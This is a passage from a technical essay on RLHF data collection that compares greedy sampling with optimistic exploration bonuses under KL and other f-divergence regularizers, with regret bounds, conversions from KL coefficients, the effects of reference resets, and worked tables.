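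A more important limitation is that the greedy and optimistic learners in the Bradley-Terry runs all took their second response from the reference policy. The comparison therefore shows only what a bonus adds for a learner that already has a steady supply of varied responses.

### How much of the exploration comes from the reference policy

One objection to the claim that greedy sampling needs no help is that half of the algorithm's responses come from a fixed policy, which never narrows, whatever the learner believes. These responses aren't chosen for their uncertainty, so the exploration they provide is passive, but a loop that samples only from its current model lacks it.

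For the Bradley-Terry model, the objection is stronger than it first appears, because the logarithmic bound can be proved without using the current policy's responses. For a given prompt, let V be the variance of the error Δ over reference responses. If one response in a pair comes from the reference, the average squared error on that pair is at least V, wherever the other response comes from, because a random quantity's mean squared distance from a fixed number is smallest when that number is its mean. The total error on past data is at most L, so after t − 1 rounds V averages at most L/(t − 1) over prompts. The variance of Δ under π′ is at most e^η V, which gives the logarithmic bound with a factor of e^η in place of e^(2η). A loop that compared one fixed answer with a fresh reference response in every round would have the same guarantee.

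Wu and colleagues' own result for fixed datasets points the same way. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, a shortfall of ε takes at most

6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 200,000. The required number again grows like 1/ε, without any loop. So these theorems, like Kang's, give no reason to think that a greedy loop learns faster than a fixed log of reference comparisons, because they too ignore the extra data that a loop collects on rare good responses.

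The current policy's own randomness is still enough for a logarithmic rate. If both responses come from the current policy, the average squared error on a pair is exactly twice the variance of Δ under that policy. The variance under π′ is at most e^(2η) times the variance under any earlier policy. The three-step proof then works as before, with a factor of ½e^(2η) instead of the e^η in the version with a reference response. At η = 1 these factors are 3.7 and 2.7, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters. At η = 10 they are about 240 million and 22,000.

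The example with options A and B shows the same pattern. Suppose the learner now sees only comparisons and believes B is worse than A by 0.5. It learns about the difference only from pairs that contain both options. If one response comes from a uniform reference policy and the other from the current policy, half of all pairs contain both options, for any η. If both responses come from the current policy, 47% of pairs contain both at η = 1, but only about one in 11,000 does at η = 20.

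### Other ways to draw the pair

Kang analyzes the version that draws both responses from the current policy, and describes it as following Wu and colleagues, although they draw the second response from the reference policy. The fast learning in Kang's online simulations therefore needed no reference responses, but Kang did not measure regularized regret in those runs. The bound in Kang's proof includes the likelihood ratio once for every response an annotator sees, so showing more responses weakens the guarantee.

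In the 2026 follow-up, Wu and colleagues draw one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. Their theorem for this scheme relies on a bonus, but it removes the factor of e^η for the KL penalty. They also ran the scheme with the bonus set to zero, on problems with 10 responses and 25 dimensions. It performed competitively with their two exploring methods, and they attribute this to the randomness of the policy. This test is more relevant to loops that sample only from recent models, though these runs used penalties other than plain KL.

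The method that did best in those experiments also has no bonus. Under a KL penalty, it draws both responses from the current policy in some rounds. In the other rounds, at least half of the total, it compares a response from a less regularized version of the policy with one from a more regularized version. These versions are the optimal policies for the same fitted reward at η + 1 and η − 1, so at η = 1 the more regularized version is the reference policy. The guarantee applies only in the limit of many comparisons, where the shortfall in J shrinks like the number of parameters divided by T.

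The second response can also be more exploratory than the reference. Lee and colleagues draw it from a fixed policy with varied responses. Their regularized regret is at most of order η d⁴ (log T)²/C, up to smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and C measures how well the fixed policy covers all their directions. This bound is not exponential in η, but C can be very small if the policy neglects some direction. Wang and colleagues go further and pick whichever second response has the greatest uncertainty given the first. This also removes the exponential factor, but it is deliberate exploration and requires the uncertainty calculation that greedy sampling avoids.

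A lab that wants to keep sampling greedily can, as a precaution, have the reference model write one response in some of the pairs. If a random fraction q of pairs includes a reference response, the argument above still works, with a factor of e^η/q. At η = 10, including one in a random tenth of pairs gives a factor of about 220,000, compared with 240 million when no pairs include one. The lab only needs to keep the original checkpoint available for sampling.

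Regularized regret, as Wu and colleagues define it, counts only the current policy's response, so it leaves out any shortfall from showing users the reference policy's responses. On the earlier prompt with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the reference policy falls short of the optimal J by 0.02 at η = 1 and by 0.31 at η = 10. If every pair in live traffic included a reference response, the uncounted shortfall at η = 10 would total about 3,100 over 10,000 rounds.

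## Set the regularization strength and keep the reference fixed

Greedy sampling works because the penalty keeps every policy close to the reference, and η sets how close. Its regret bound contains a factor of e^(2η), which grows about 3,000-fold as η rises from 1 to 5. The bounds for optimistic algorithms lack this factor, so η largely determines whether the theory supports greedy collection. But labs set a KL coefficient, and converting it to η requires knowing the reward scale. If a lab also replaces the reference policy during the run, even the converted value no longer describes the loop.

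### What an exploration bonus changes

The standard optimistic algorithm for this objective is KL-UCB, from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. It receives a numerical reward for each response instead of a comparison. In each round it fits a reward function r̂ by least squares and adds the bonus

b(x, a) = min(1, c × U(x, a)).

Here U is the uncertainty that also defines the eluder dimension, and the multiplier c grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. KL-UCB then draws its response from π_ref(a | x) × exp(η(r̂(x, a) + b(x, a))) / Z(x). Its regularized regret is at most of order

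η × d × log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidates. This bound is linear in η, not exponential.

The bonus removes the exponential factor because, with high probability, it makes r̂ + b at least the true reward for every response. The current policy then favors the responses whose rewards are most overestimated, so its samples contain the largest errors, and the proof can bound the loss using those samples alone. A greedy learner may instead underestimate a response's reward and then rarely sample the response where its error is largest. The greedy proof uses the likelihood ratio to cover that case, which introduces the factor e^(2η).

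Ji and colleagues use a simpler bonus for a problem with K unrelated options and no prompts. An option with n trials gets a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n), and the total is capped at 1, as described earlier. With T = 10,000, K = 4 and δ = 0.05, an option whose rewards average 0.5 stays at the cap until it has had 109 trials. While all four options are at the cap, their estimates are equal and the algorithm samples from the reference policy, so deliberate exploration under a KL penalty can start out as passive exploration.

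### When logarithmic regret is possible at all

Ji and colleagues found how the best achievable regret for this problem depends on η. The table leaves out constants and factors logarithmic in K and 1/δ.

| Regularization | Regret of KL-UCB is at most | Every algorithm has, on some problem, at least |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK (log T)² | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

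For T = 10,000 and K = 4, the threshold is η = 50. Below it, regret can grow logarithmically. Above it, the penalty is too weak to help, and the worst case is the square-root growth of an ordinary bandit. (The lower bound for weak regularization requires at least nine options, so with four options only the upper bound is proved on that side.)

The threshold comes from comparing the estimation error with 1/η. After T rounds spread over K options, each option has about T/K trials, and its estimated reward is off by around √(K/T). The policy multiplies this error by η in the exponent. If the product is well below 1, the loss in reward grows only with the square of the error, as before. If the product is well above 1, the policy puts most of its probability on the wrong option, and the loss is the full gap in reward. The threshold is at η√(K/T) = 1.

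The lower bounds follow the same logic. For weak regularization, Ji and colleagues adapt the classical argument about small gaps. They take two problems in which the value of one rarely tried option differs by about √(K/T). That difference is too small to detect in T rounds, so the total regret on one of the problems is about √(KT).

That pair is too easy under strong regularization, because a near-optimal policy gives the disputed option only about 1/K of the probability, so a mistake about it causes little loss. Ji and colleagues instead make half of the options uncertain at once. At round t, an algorithm still cannot resolve gaps of about √(K/t) for a constant fraction of them. The combined loss is of order ηK/t, and summing over rounds gives the logarithm.

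For a given η, the threshold also gives a time. The loop behaves like an ordinary bandit until about round η²K, and then its regret begins to flatten. In simulations of KL-UCB with four options and a million rounds, Ji and colleagues set η to 5, 20, 100 and 500, for which η²K is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and 1,000,000. They varied the gap between the options and recorded the worst regret at each round. Without regularization, that regret grew like √t from about round 100 onward. For every finite η, its growth slowed gradually, and it slowed more for smaller η.

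A language model has too many possible responses to treat each as a separate option. For general reward classes, Wang and colleagues give a second bound for KL-UCB, of order √(Td log(NT/δ)), which does not depend on η. This bound is tighter than the first when η exceeds √(T/(d log(NT/δ))), which is about 6 for T = 100,000, d = 100, a million candidates (N) and δ = 0.05. But nobody has proved matching lower bounds for that setting, so a better algorithm might keep a logarithmic rate above this threshold.

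Beyond the threshold, even the best algorithm cannot avoid square-root regret, but this does not mean that greedy sampling is safe up to η = 50. At that value, the factor e^(2η) in the greedy bound is about 10^43.

### Where the greedy guarantee loses to the optimistic one

Wang and colleagues compare the two bounds directly. Their greedy bound is of order η e^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ), so cancelling the common factors leaves a simple condition. The greedy guarantee is sharper when

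e^(2η) log T is less than d.

The factor is e^(3η) for general preferences. The argument in the previous section reduces it to e^η for Bradley-Terry comparisons in which the reference policy generates one response of each pair. The table shows how large the eluder dimension must be for the greedy bound to be the tighter one at T = 100,000.

| η | Bradley-Terry, e^(2η) | Bradley-Terry with e^η | General preferences, e^(3η) |
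|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 31 | 230 |
| 2 | 630 | 85 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 1,700 | 38 million |
| 10 | 5.6 billion | 250,000 | 120 trillion |

The eluder dimension d cannot exceed the number of rounds T, because each round adds at most 1 to it. Over 100,000 rounds, the e^(2η) bound therefore cannot be the tighter one above η = 4.5, however complicated the reward functions are. If the factor is e^η instead, the limit is about 9. For rewards that are linear in p features, d is roughly p log T, so log T cancels and the condition for the e^(2η) bound becomes η < ½ log p. A reward model that is linear in 4,096 features would meet this condition up to about η = 4.2, ignoring constants.

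These comparisons use upper bounds on regret, so the algorithm with the larger bound may still have the smaller regret. A better proof can also move the crossover without any change to the algorithms, as has already happened for K unrelated options. The original KL-UCB bound is about ηK² (log T)², and the greedy bound is about η e^(2η) K (log T)². With these bounds, greedy sampling has the smaller one when e^(2η) is below K, which for 100 options means up to η = 2.3. A sharper analysis by Ji and colleagues reduces the KL-UCB bound to ηK (log T)², which is below the greedy bound at every η.

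The lower bound gives firmer support for skipping the bonus. For K unrelated options and a small, fixed η, every algorithm has regret of at least order ηK log T on some problem. Greedy sampling is within a factor of e^(2η) log T of that, up to constants. At η = 1, e^(2η) is 7.4, so even a perfect exploration strategy could improve on the greedy guarantee by at most a factor of about 7.4 log T, again up to constants. At η = 10, e^(2η) is 485 million, so the result no longer rules out a large benefit from exploring.

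### The crossover in simulation

Wang and colleagues also compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB, using numerical rewards, on a small problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η. As η increased, it tended to settle on inferior actions, and KL-UCB eventually had lower regret. They plot the crossover but do not state the η at which it occurs.

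They describe the results as closely matching the theory. The order in which the methods win does match, but the bounds do not seem to predict the η at which the lead changes well. With nine context-action pairs, the eluder dimension d is at most about 62 over 5,000 rounds (taking λ = 1), so the condition e^(2η) log T < d fails above η = 1. On a grid that extends to 2,000, "moderate" values presumably lie well above 1, so greedy sampling probably kept its lead at larger η than the bounds suggest.

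One reason is that the greedy bound assumes the worst likelihood ratio in every round. The bonus must also be large enough to cover every candidate function, and much of that margin is unnecessary with only five candidates. The experiment is too small to provide a threshold for language models, but it shows that exceeding the theoretical crossover does not necessarily mean greedy collection has failed.

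### Converting a KL coefficient into η

The theory assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A lab typically maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, with rewards on some other scale. Dividing that objective by the range R of the rewards does not change which policy is best, but it puts the rewards on the theory's scale and turns the coefficient into β/R. Therefore

η = R / β.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the same conversion, dividing the KL coefficient by the scale of the task reward. The relevant scale is the reward gap between the best and worst responses to a single prompt, since only reward differences within a prompt affect the policy.

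For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the lab can estimate R from win rates. If the best response to a prompt beats the worst with probability p, their rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)). A 90% win rate means a range of 2.2, and a 99% win rate means 4.6. This also works for DPO, which has no separate reward model to inspect. (A wide range has a second cost, because one-sided comparisons carry less information.)

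| Training setup | R | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect, scored 1 or 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Correct or incorrect, scored 1 or 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Correctness and format, each worth up to 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Reward model, best response beats worst 99% of the time | 4.6 | 0.1 | 46 |
| No KL penalty | any | 0 | infinite |

The coefficients in the table are realistic. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning for language models, calls β ≤ 0.1 the standard regime and notes that penalties are usually minimal. With rewards between 0 and 1, β ≤ 0.1 means η is at least 10. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training reports for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models describe dropping the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

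So common settings are far outside the range where the greedy theorems are informative. With a reward range of 4.6, a lab would need β = 2.3 to bring η down to 2, which is 23 times the largest coefficient in ARMOR's standard regime. The lab would also lose a good deal of reward. On the earlier prompt with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the optimal policy at η = 2 gives the better response only 27% of the time. A lab that keeps its usual coefficient may still do well with greedy collection, but it needs evidence from its own loop because the bounds guarantee almost nothing at that coefficient.

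The way the trainer adds up the penalty can change η even when β stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token carries a penalty of β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference, and the reward arrives at the end of the response. The token penalties then sum to β times the log-ratio for the whole response, so the formula for η applies directly. If the trainer instead averaged the penalties over a 500-token response and left the reward unchanged, the penalty would be 500 times weaker and η 500 times larger.

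Reward normalization also affects the regularization strength. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to a prompt, although Ackermann and colleagues use a variant without this step. If the current model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, a 0-or-1 reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by it widens the reward range from 1 to about 10, so β = 0.1 corresponds to an η of about 100. At a 50% success rate, the same β gives an η of 20. Normalization therefore weakens the penalty most on hard prompts, where losing a promising response does the most harm.

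### Large η and a narrowing model

The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among responses with equal rewards, even at large η, but a trained network may not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02 (η = 50), averaged over eight random base models, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but the entropy had fallen to 0.23. The trained models were at a total variation distance of 0.70 from the target distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A bigram model chosen to minimize that distance reached 0.36, so the limits of what such models can represent don't fully explain the narrowing.

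*ARMOR* traces this kind of collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. The penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but it only weakly discourages dropping responses that the reference would give. If all responses are equally good and a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference's probability, while keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, its KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.69. The loss in J is then 0.69 at η = 1, 0.069 at η = 10 and 0.014 at η = 50. An imperfect optimizer can easily leave a loss that small uncorrected.

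This matters for greedy collection because the theorems require every response to keep at least e^(−η) of its reference probability. The exact optimum meets that minimum, but a network that has dropped half the responses falls below it on those responses. The average KL divergence may not reveal the problem, since it is averaged only over responses the current policy still produces. *ARMOR* therefore also tracks the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the reference policy's responses, which rises when the trained model drops some of them.

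### What happens when the reference moves

Some training methods replace the reference during the run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically sets it to a recent snapshot of the model and restarts the optimizer, because the KL term comes to dominate the loss as training progresses and shrinks the updates. A reset brings the accumulated penalty back to zero, which allows larger updates again.

If a lab resets the reference after every round and then solves the next problem exactly, the exponents add up. Let π₀ be the original reference and r̂₁, …, r̂_k the fitted rewards. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

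π₀(a | x) × exp(η(r̂₁(x, a) + … + r̂_k(x, a))).

Each fitted reward lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and k. The probability of a response can therefore rise or fall from its original value by a factor of up to e^(kη). If the fitted reward is the same every time, the result is identical to a single optimization with strength kη. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* likewise states that round m with resets is equivalent to one optimization against the original reference with the coefficient divided by m.

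A lab that starts at η = 1 thus reaches the equivalent of η = 10 after ten rounds, even though β in its configuration file hasn't changed. After k rounds, two policies from the run can differ by a factor of e^(2kη), so over those ten rounds the eluder dimension needed for the greedy bound to be the smaller one rises from 85 to 5.6 billion at T = 100,000. A moving-average reference like Meta's has a similar but slower effect because it follows the model.

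Resets also preserve old mistakes. Suppose the original reference gives options A and B equal probability, B is better by 0.1, and η = 1. The learner wrongly rates B as worse by 0.5 for ten rounds and then estimates the difference correctly. With a fixed reference, B's probability is 0.38 during the bad rounds and 0.525 as soon as the estimate is right. With resets, it falls to 0.0067 by the tenth round. Each correct round then adds 0.1 to B's log-odds of −5, so B needs another 50 rounds to reach equal probability with A. While B's probability is low, the learner collects little new data on it, which makes a wrong estimate less likely to be corrected in the first place.

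If the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, even a learner that knows the true rewards moves away from the original target. On the prompt with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of the better response rises from 0.1 to 0.98 after ten rounds at η = 1, while the optimum of the original objective gives it only 0.17. The round-ten policy falls 1.64 short of the optimum on that objective, so its regularized regret keeps growing. This drift is desirable if the lab wants maximum reward, but the logarithmic guarantees no longer apply.

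### The case for resets

A serious argument for moving the reference concerns optimization. The greedy theorems assume that the lab finds the exact optimum for each fitted reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a basic policy-gradient method may take exponentially long to get close to the highest reward, even with exact gradients and a base model that gives the best response with probability of at least one sixth. In the paper's example, the expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. The gradient pushes each response in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

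A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent coverage from collapsing. Getting within ε of the highest reward requires a weak penalty, with η of order 1/ε, or around 100 for a shortfall of 0.01. A penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. Resetting the reference avoids this problem because each stage can use a strong penalty. Each stage moves the policy a short distance and then resets the reference to the new policy, and repeating this eventually reaches the unregularized optimum. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, a method that reset the reference every 100 steps improved its coverage throughout and converged faster than the one with a fixed reference.

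Ackermann and colleagues found a different benefit of resets in training with reward models. The resets led the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes affect it less and the reward model was more accurate. Performance on a summarization task also improved.

These results do not contradict the case for a fixed reference in greedy collection. Huang and colleagues study how to maximize a reward that the learner can observe for any response it samples, and judge the result by plain reward. They do not study whether a reward model fitted to a few comparisons will recover from an early mistake.

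A lab can get some of the optimization benefit without weakening the regularization between rounds. After fitting r̂, it can split the update into k stages, each with strength η/k, and reset the reference to the current policy after each stage. For example, an update with η = 10 could be split into ten stages of strength 1. The exponents add up to ηr̂, so solving each stage exactly gives the same policy as one update of strength η. When new labels arrive, the lab returns to the original checkpoint and repeats the process with the new fit. The greedy guarantees depend only on the policy at the end of each update, so they still hold if every stage is solved accurately. This takes more computation because every round starts again from the original model.

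If restarting is too expensive, the lab can divide the target η across the rounds. With ten rounds and a target of η = 2, it can use strength 0.2 in each round and reset the reference after each one. The final policy then stays within a factor of e² of the original reference, but it reflects the average of all ten fitted rewards, including the early ones based on the fewest labels.

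## Choose the regularizer

The case for greedy sampling relies on two effects of the KL penalty: small errors reduce performance only in proportion to their square, and every response keeps some probability. The first effect comes from the penalty's curvature, which many other regularizers share. The second depends on how the penalty behaves as a response's probability approaches zero, and a regularizer can have one property without the other.

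### Curvature alone makes errors cheap

Let ‖p − q‖ be the sum, over all responses, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that policies p and q assign. A regularizer ψ is *m-strongly convex* if, for any two policies and any α between 0 and 1,

ψ(αp + (1 − α)q) ≤ αψ(p) + (1 − α)ψ(q) − (m/2) α(1 − α) ‖p − q‖².

Ordinary convexity is the case m = 0, and the KL divergence from the reference policy has m = 1. If the objective is average reward minus ψ/η, a policy at distance D from the optimal policy has an objective value at least mD²/(2η) below the maximum.

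This is enough to prove that the learner's shortfall grows at most with the square of its reward errors. Suppose the learner's policy is optimal for its estimated rewards and lies at distance D from the truly optimal policy. The learner's policy then beats the truly optimal one by at least mD²/(2η) under the estimated rewards. If the errors lie within a range of width w, replacing the estimates with the true rewards shifts the comparison by at most wD/2. The true shortfall is therefore at most wD/2 − mD²/(2η), which is at most ηw²/(8m) for any D. For KL, this gives the earlier bound of ηw²/8 without using the exponential formula for the optimal policy.

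### The same result without a reward function

Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for general preferences. They give each response a known vector φ of d features, with length at most 1, and model the probability that a beats b as

P(x, a, b) = σ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b)).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, so the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a sum to 1. The model can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three responses have two-dimensional feature vectors of length 1 at 120-degree angles, and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next one in the cycle two-thirds of the time.

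The greedy policy is the equilibrium of the regularized game under the fitted matrix. Its gap G is how far it falls below an even score against its strongest opponent under the true preferences, penalties included. Lee and colleagues' theorem, with the logistic function above, gives

G ≤ (η/(8m) + 1/4) × ε².

Here ε² is the average squared error over the greedy policy's responses. The error for each response is its largest log-odds error against any possible opponent. The proof has four steps.

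1. Under the fitted preferences, the greedy policy scores at least 1/2 against everyone. G is therefore at most the amount by which the fitted model overstates its win probability against the true strongest opponent. The penalties are the same under both models and cancel.
2. Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, under both models. The overstatement can therefore be large only if the opponent differs from the greedy policy. If D is the distance between them, the overstatement is at most Dε/4 + ε²/8.
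3. The opponent minimizes a strongly convex function, and the greedy policy would score 1/2 against itself. Strong convexity therefore gives G ≥ mD²/(2η), so D is at most √(2ηG/m).
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives G ≤ (ε/4)√(2ηG/m) + ε²/8. The gap now appears on both sides, which is why Lee and colleagues call the inequality self-bounding. Since √G grows more slowly than G, the inequality limits G, and solving it gives the theorem.

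Without strong convexity, step 3 fails. D could then be as large as 2, and the bound on G would be proportional to ε instead of ε².

### The price is a policy that covers every direction

The theorem has no factor that is exponential in η, but it requires a small error against every possible opponent, including those whose responses the learner has never seen. Lee and colleagues' greedy algorithm gets the data for this from the fixed, varied exploration policy that supplies the second response in each pair, since curvature doesn't provide them. They assume that for every unit vector v, the average of (v·φ)² under this policy is at least C. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, C cannot exceed 1/d.

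For a general regularizer, the greedy algorithm's regularized regret is at most the smaller of two quantities, up to constants:

η d⁴ (log T)² / (mC)  and  d² √(T/C) log T.

The second bound doesn't involve the regularizer. With m = 1, five features and the best possible C of 1/5, the logarithmic bound is smaller after a million rounds only if η is below about 1.5. After 100 million rounds, η must be below about 11. Both bounds are also large. With 25 features, d⁴/C is at least about 9.8 million.

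Lee and colleagues also analyze *explore-then-commit*. Both players sample from the exploration policy for T₀ rounds, the learner fits Θ once, and both players use the resulting equilibrium policy from then on. Exploration adds about T₀ to the regret. The squared error is then about 1/T₀, so the remaining rounds add about ηT/T₀ in total. The best choice of T₀ is near √(ηT), which gives regret of the same order. If the regret per round were proportional to the error rather than its square, the total would be about T₀ + T/√T₀, and the best achievable order would be T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds at η = 1, regret would be about 100 in the first case and 464 in the second, ignoring constants.

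If Θ has rank 2r, the full bound is of order √(ηrT/m)/C², up to logarithms. It has no separate factor of d, although 1/C² is at least d². The theorem also requires T to be at least of order rd/C⁴, which is about 10 million for 25 features even when r = 1 and C is as large as possible.

Finding the exploration policy takes prompts but no labels. Given a finite list of candidate policies that includes the best one, Lee and colleagues show that

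32 log(2dM/δ) / C²

prompts are enough to pick one with at least half the best coverage, where M is the number of candidates. With 25 features, 1,000 candidates, C = 1/25 and δ = 0.05, this is about 276,000 prompts. With 4,096 features and C = 1/4,096, it is about 10 billion. Their other method builds the policy by repeatedly choosing the response whose features the previous choices cover least. That is deliberate exploration, though it needs no annotator.

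Lee and colleagues suggest that labs already get such variety by using several models or sampling temperatures. This is plausible for common kinds of variation, but C depends on the most neglected direction, and higher temperatures may add little variety there. Their result shows that, for many regularizers, curvature keeps errors from doing much harm. The errors themselves become small because half of the responses come from a policy that covers everything.

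### Penalties built from likelihood ratios

A lab without such a policy depends more on the regularizer to keep responses likely enough to be sampled. Wu and colleagues (2026) study *f-divergences*, which average a function f of the likelihood ratio u = π/π_ref over the reference policy's responses, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL penalty used so far is the case f(u) = u log u, called *reverse KL*. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies, which gives f(u) = −log u.

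When f satisfies a condition described below, the optimal policy is

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × h(η(r(x, a) − λ(x))),

where h is the inverse of the derivative f′, and λ(x) makes the probabilities add to 1. For reverse KL, h is an exponential, which gives the familiar formula. For forward KL, the policy is π_ref(a | x) / (η(λ(x) − r(x, a))).

The condition is that f′ is undefined at zero. In the cases that qualify, the slope of f falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so raising a response's probability slightly above zero always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. Total variation and pure chi-squared have a finite slope at zero, so their optimal policies can assign some responses zero probability.

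| Regularizer | f(u) | Meets the condition | m is at least | Constant at ratio u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | Yes | near 0 | u |
| Reverse plus forward KL | u log u − log u | Yes | 1 | u/(1 + u) |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | Yes | near 0 | 1 + u |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u log u + (u − 1)² | Yes | 3 | 1/(1 + 2u) |
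| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | No | 2 | not covered |
| Total variation | ½ \|u − 1\| | No | 0 | not covered |

Pure chi-squared regularization can stop a greedy learner from sampling a response, even though it is strongly convex and therefore covered by Lee and colleagues' theorem.

The last column matters for Wu and colleagues' optimistic algorithm. Its regularized regret is at most of order

η × K × d × log(NT/δ),

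where d is now the eluder dimension, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and K is the largest value of the constant over all policies the loop might adopt. For reverse KL, K is 1. For the two penalties that add a second term to reverse KL, it is below 1.

The bound is logarithmic in T for every f that meets the condition, but K can be enormous. Suppose the regularizer is forward KL, one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of e^(−50), and all others have a reward of 0. At η = 10, the optimal policy gives the rare response a probability of about 0.9, so u and therefore K are about 5 × 10²¹.

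Lee and colleagues' logarithmic bound has a similar problem. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that the strong convexity of forward KL is proportional to the smallest reference probability. They avoid that dependence for fixed datasets by deliberately underestimating rewards. Their proof needs the estimates to lie below the true rewards, so it doesn't carry over to an optimistic online learner.

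### Sampling where the policy is most sensitive

Wu and colleagues' second algorithm, which did best in their experiments, samples each response in proportion to π_ref × h′, because when the derivative h′ is large, a small error in a response's reward changes its probability a lot. In some rounds, the algorithm favors high estimated rewards when sampling one response in the pair and low ones when sampling the other, in case the current estimates are badly wrong.

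Under reverse KL, h′ equals h, which gives the version described earlier. Under chi-squared plus KL, the greedy probability is divided by 1 + 2u and renormalized, which moves samples back towards the reference policy. Under forward KL, the greedy probability is multiplied by u, which concentrates samples further on responses the policy has already made more likely.

The rule works because the curvature of the objective at the optimum matches the covariance of the reward model's gradients under this sampling distribution. The labels are therefore most informative about the errors that lower the objective most. But h′ depends only on the estimated rewards, not on the number of comparisons behind them, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a poor response that has been compared many times from one that was unlucky in its only comparison.

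### Removing the exponential factor

A regularizer can be strongly convex as a function of the policy even if its f is not strongly convex. Reverse KL is an example, because its f is u log u, whose second derivative, 1/u, approaches zero as u grows. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that this difference affects how much data is needed. If the second derivative of f is always at least κ, a fixed set of about η log N/(κε) reference responses is enough for a shortfall of ε, regardless of how often the reference policy gives the responses that the optimal policy favors. For reverse KL, they prove that the number needed must depend on that frequency.

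This is because h′ is then at most 1/κ, so the shortfall is at most η/(2κ) times the variance of the reward errors over reference responses. Comparisons that include a reference response measure exactly this variance, so the earlier argument about them extends to these penalties, and a greedy loop has logarithmic regularized regret without a bonus or an exponential factor. For chi-squared plus KL, κ is 2, so at η = 10 the factor multiplying the variance is 2.5, compared with about 110,000 in the reverse KL bound.

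The drawback of chi-squared plus KL is that it moves the policy much less than reverse KL at the same η. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 + η/2, while reverse KL can multiply it by up to e^η. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1 and a total reference probability of 0.001, and all others have a reward of 0. To produce good responses half the time, reverse KL needs an η of about 7, and chi-squared plus KL needs about 1,000. Much of the exponential factor that chi-squared plus KL avoids therefore returns as a larger η. To reach the factor of exp(25) from the Anthropic run mentioned earlier, chi-squared plus KL would need an η above 100 billion.

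### What each penalty does to rare and unlucky responses

The next table returns to options A and B, which the reference policy produces equally often. After B's failed trial, the learner estimates that B is worse by 0.5. The middle columns give the probability that greedy sampling tries B again. The last column uses the earlier prompt with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, and gives the better response's probability at η = 10. That probability started at 0.1.

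| Regularizer | Strength near the reference | B at η = 1 | B at η = 10 | B at η = 20 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 0.98 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.38 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.85 |
| Reverse plus forward KL | 2 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.064 | 0.71 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.0023 | 0.000015 | 0.998 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 3 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.31 |
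| Chi-squared | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Penalties with the same η can differ in strength. The second column gives the second derivative of f at u = 1, which measures how sharply the penalty rises for small departures from the reference. By this measure, chi-squared plus KL is three times as strong as reverse KL. Chi-squared plus KL at η = 30 therefore matches reverse KL at η = 10 near the reference, but it gives B a probability of 0.000017, compared with 0.0067 for reverse KL.

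This also complicates Wu and colleagues' finding that both mixed penalties led to smaller shortfalls than reverse KL on their small linear problems. They connect the difference to the smaller constants, but unless the runs adjusted η to match the penalties' strength, part of it reflects a heavier penalty. Each shortfall also refers to a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty yields more reward from the same labels.

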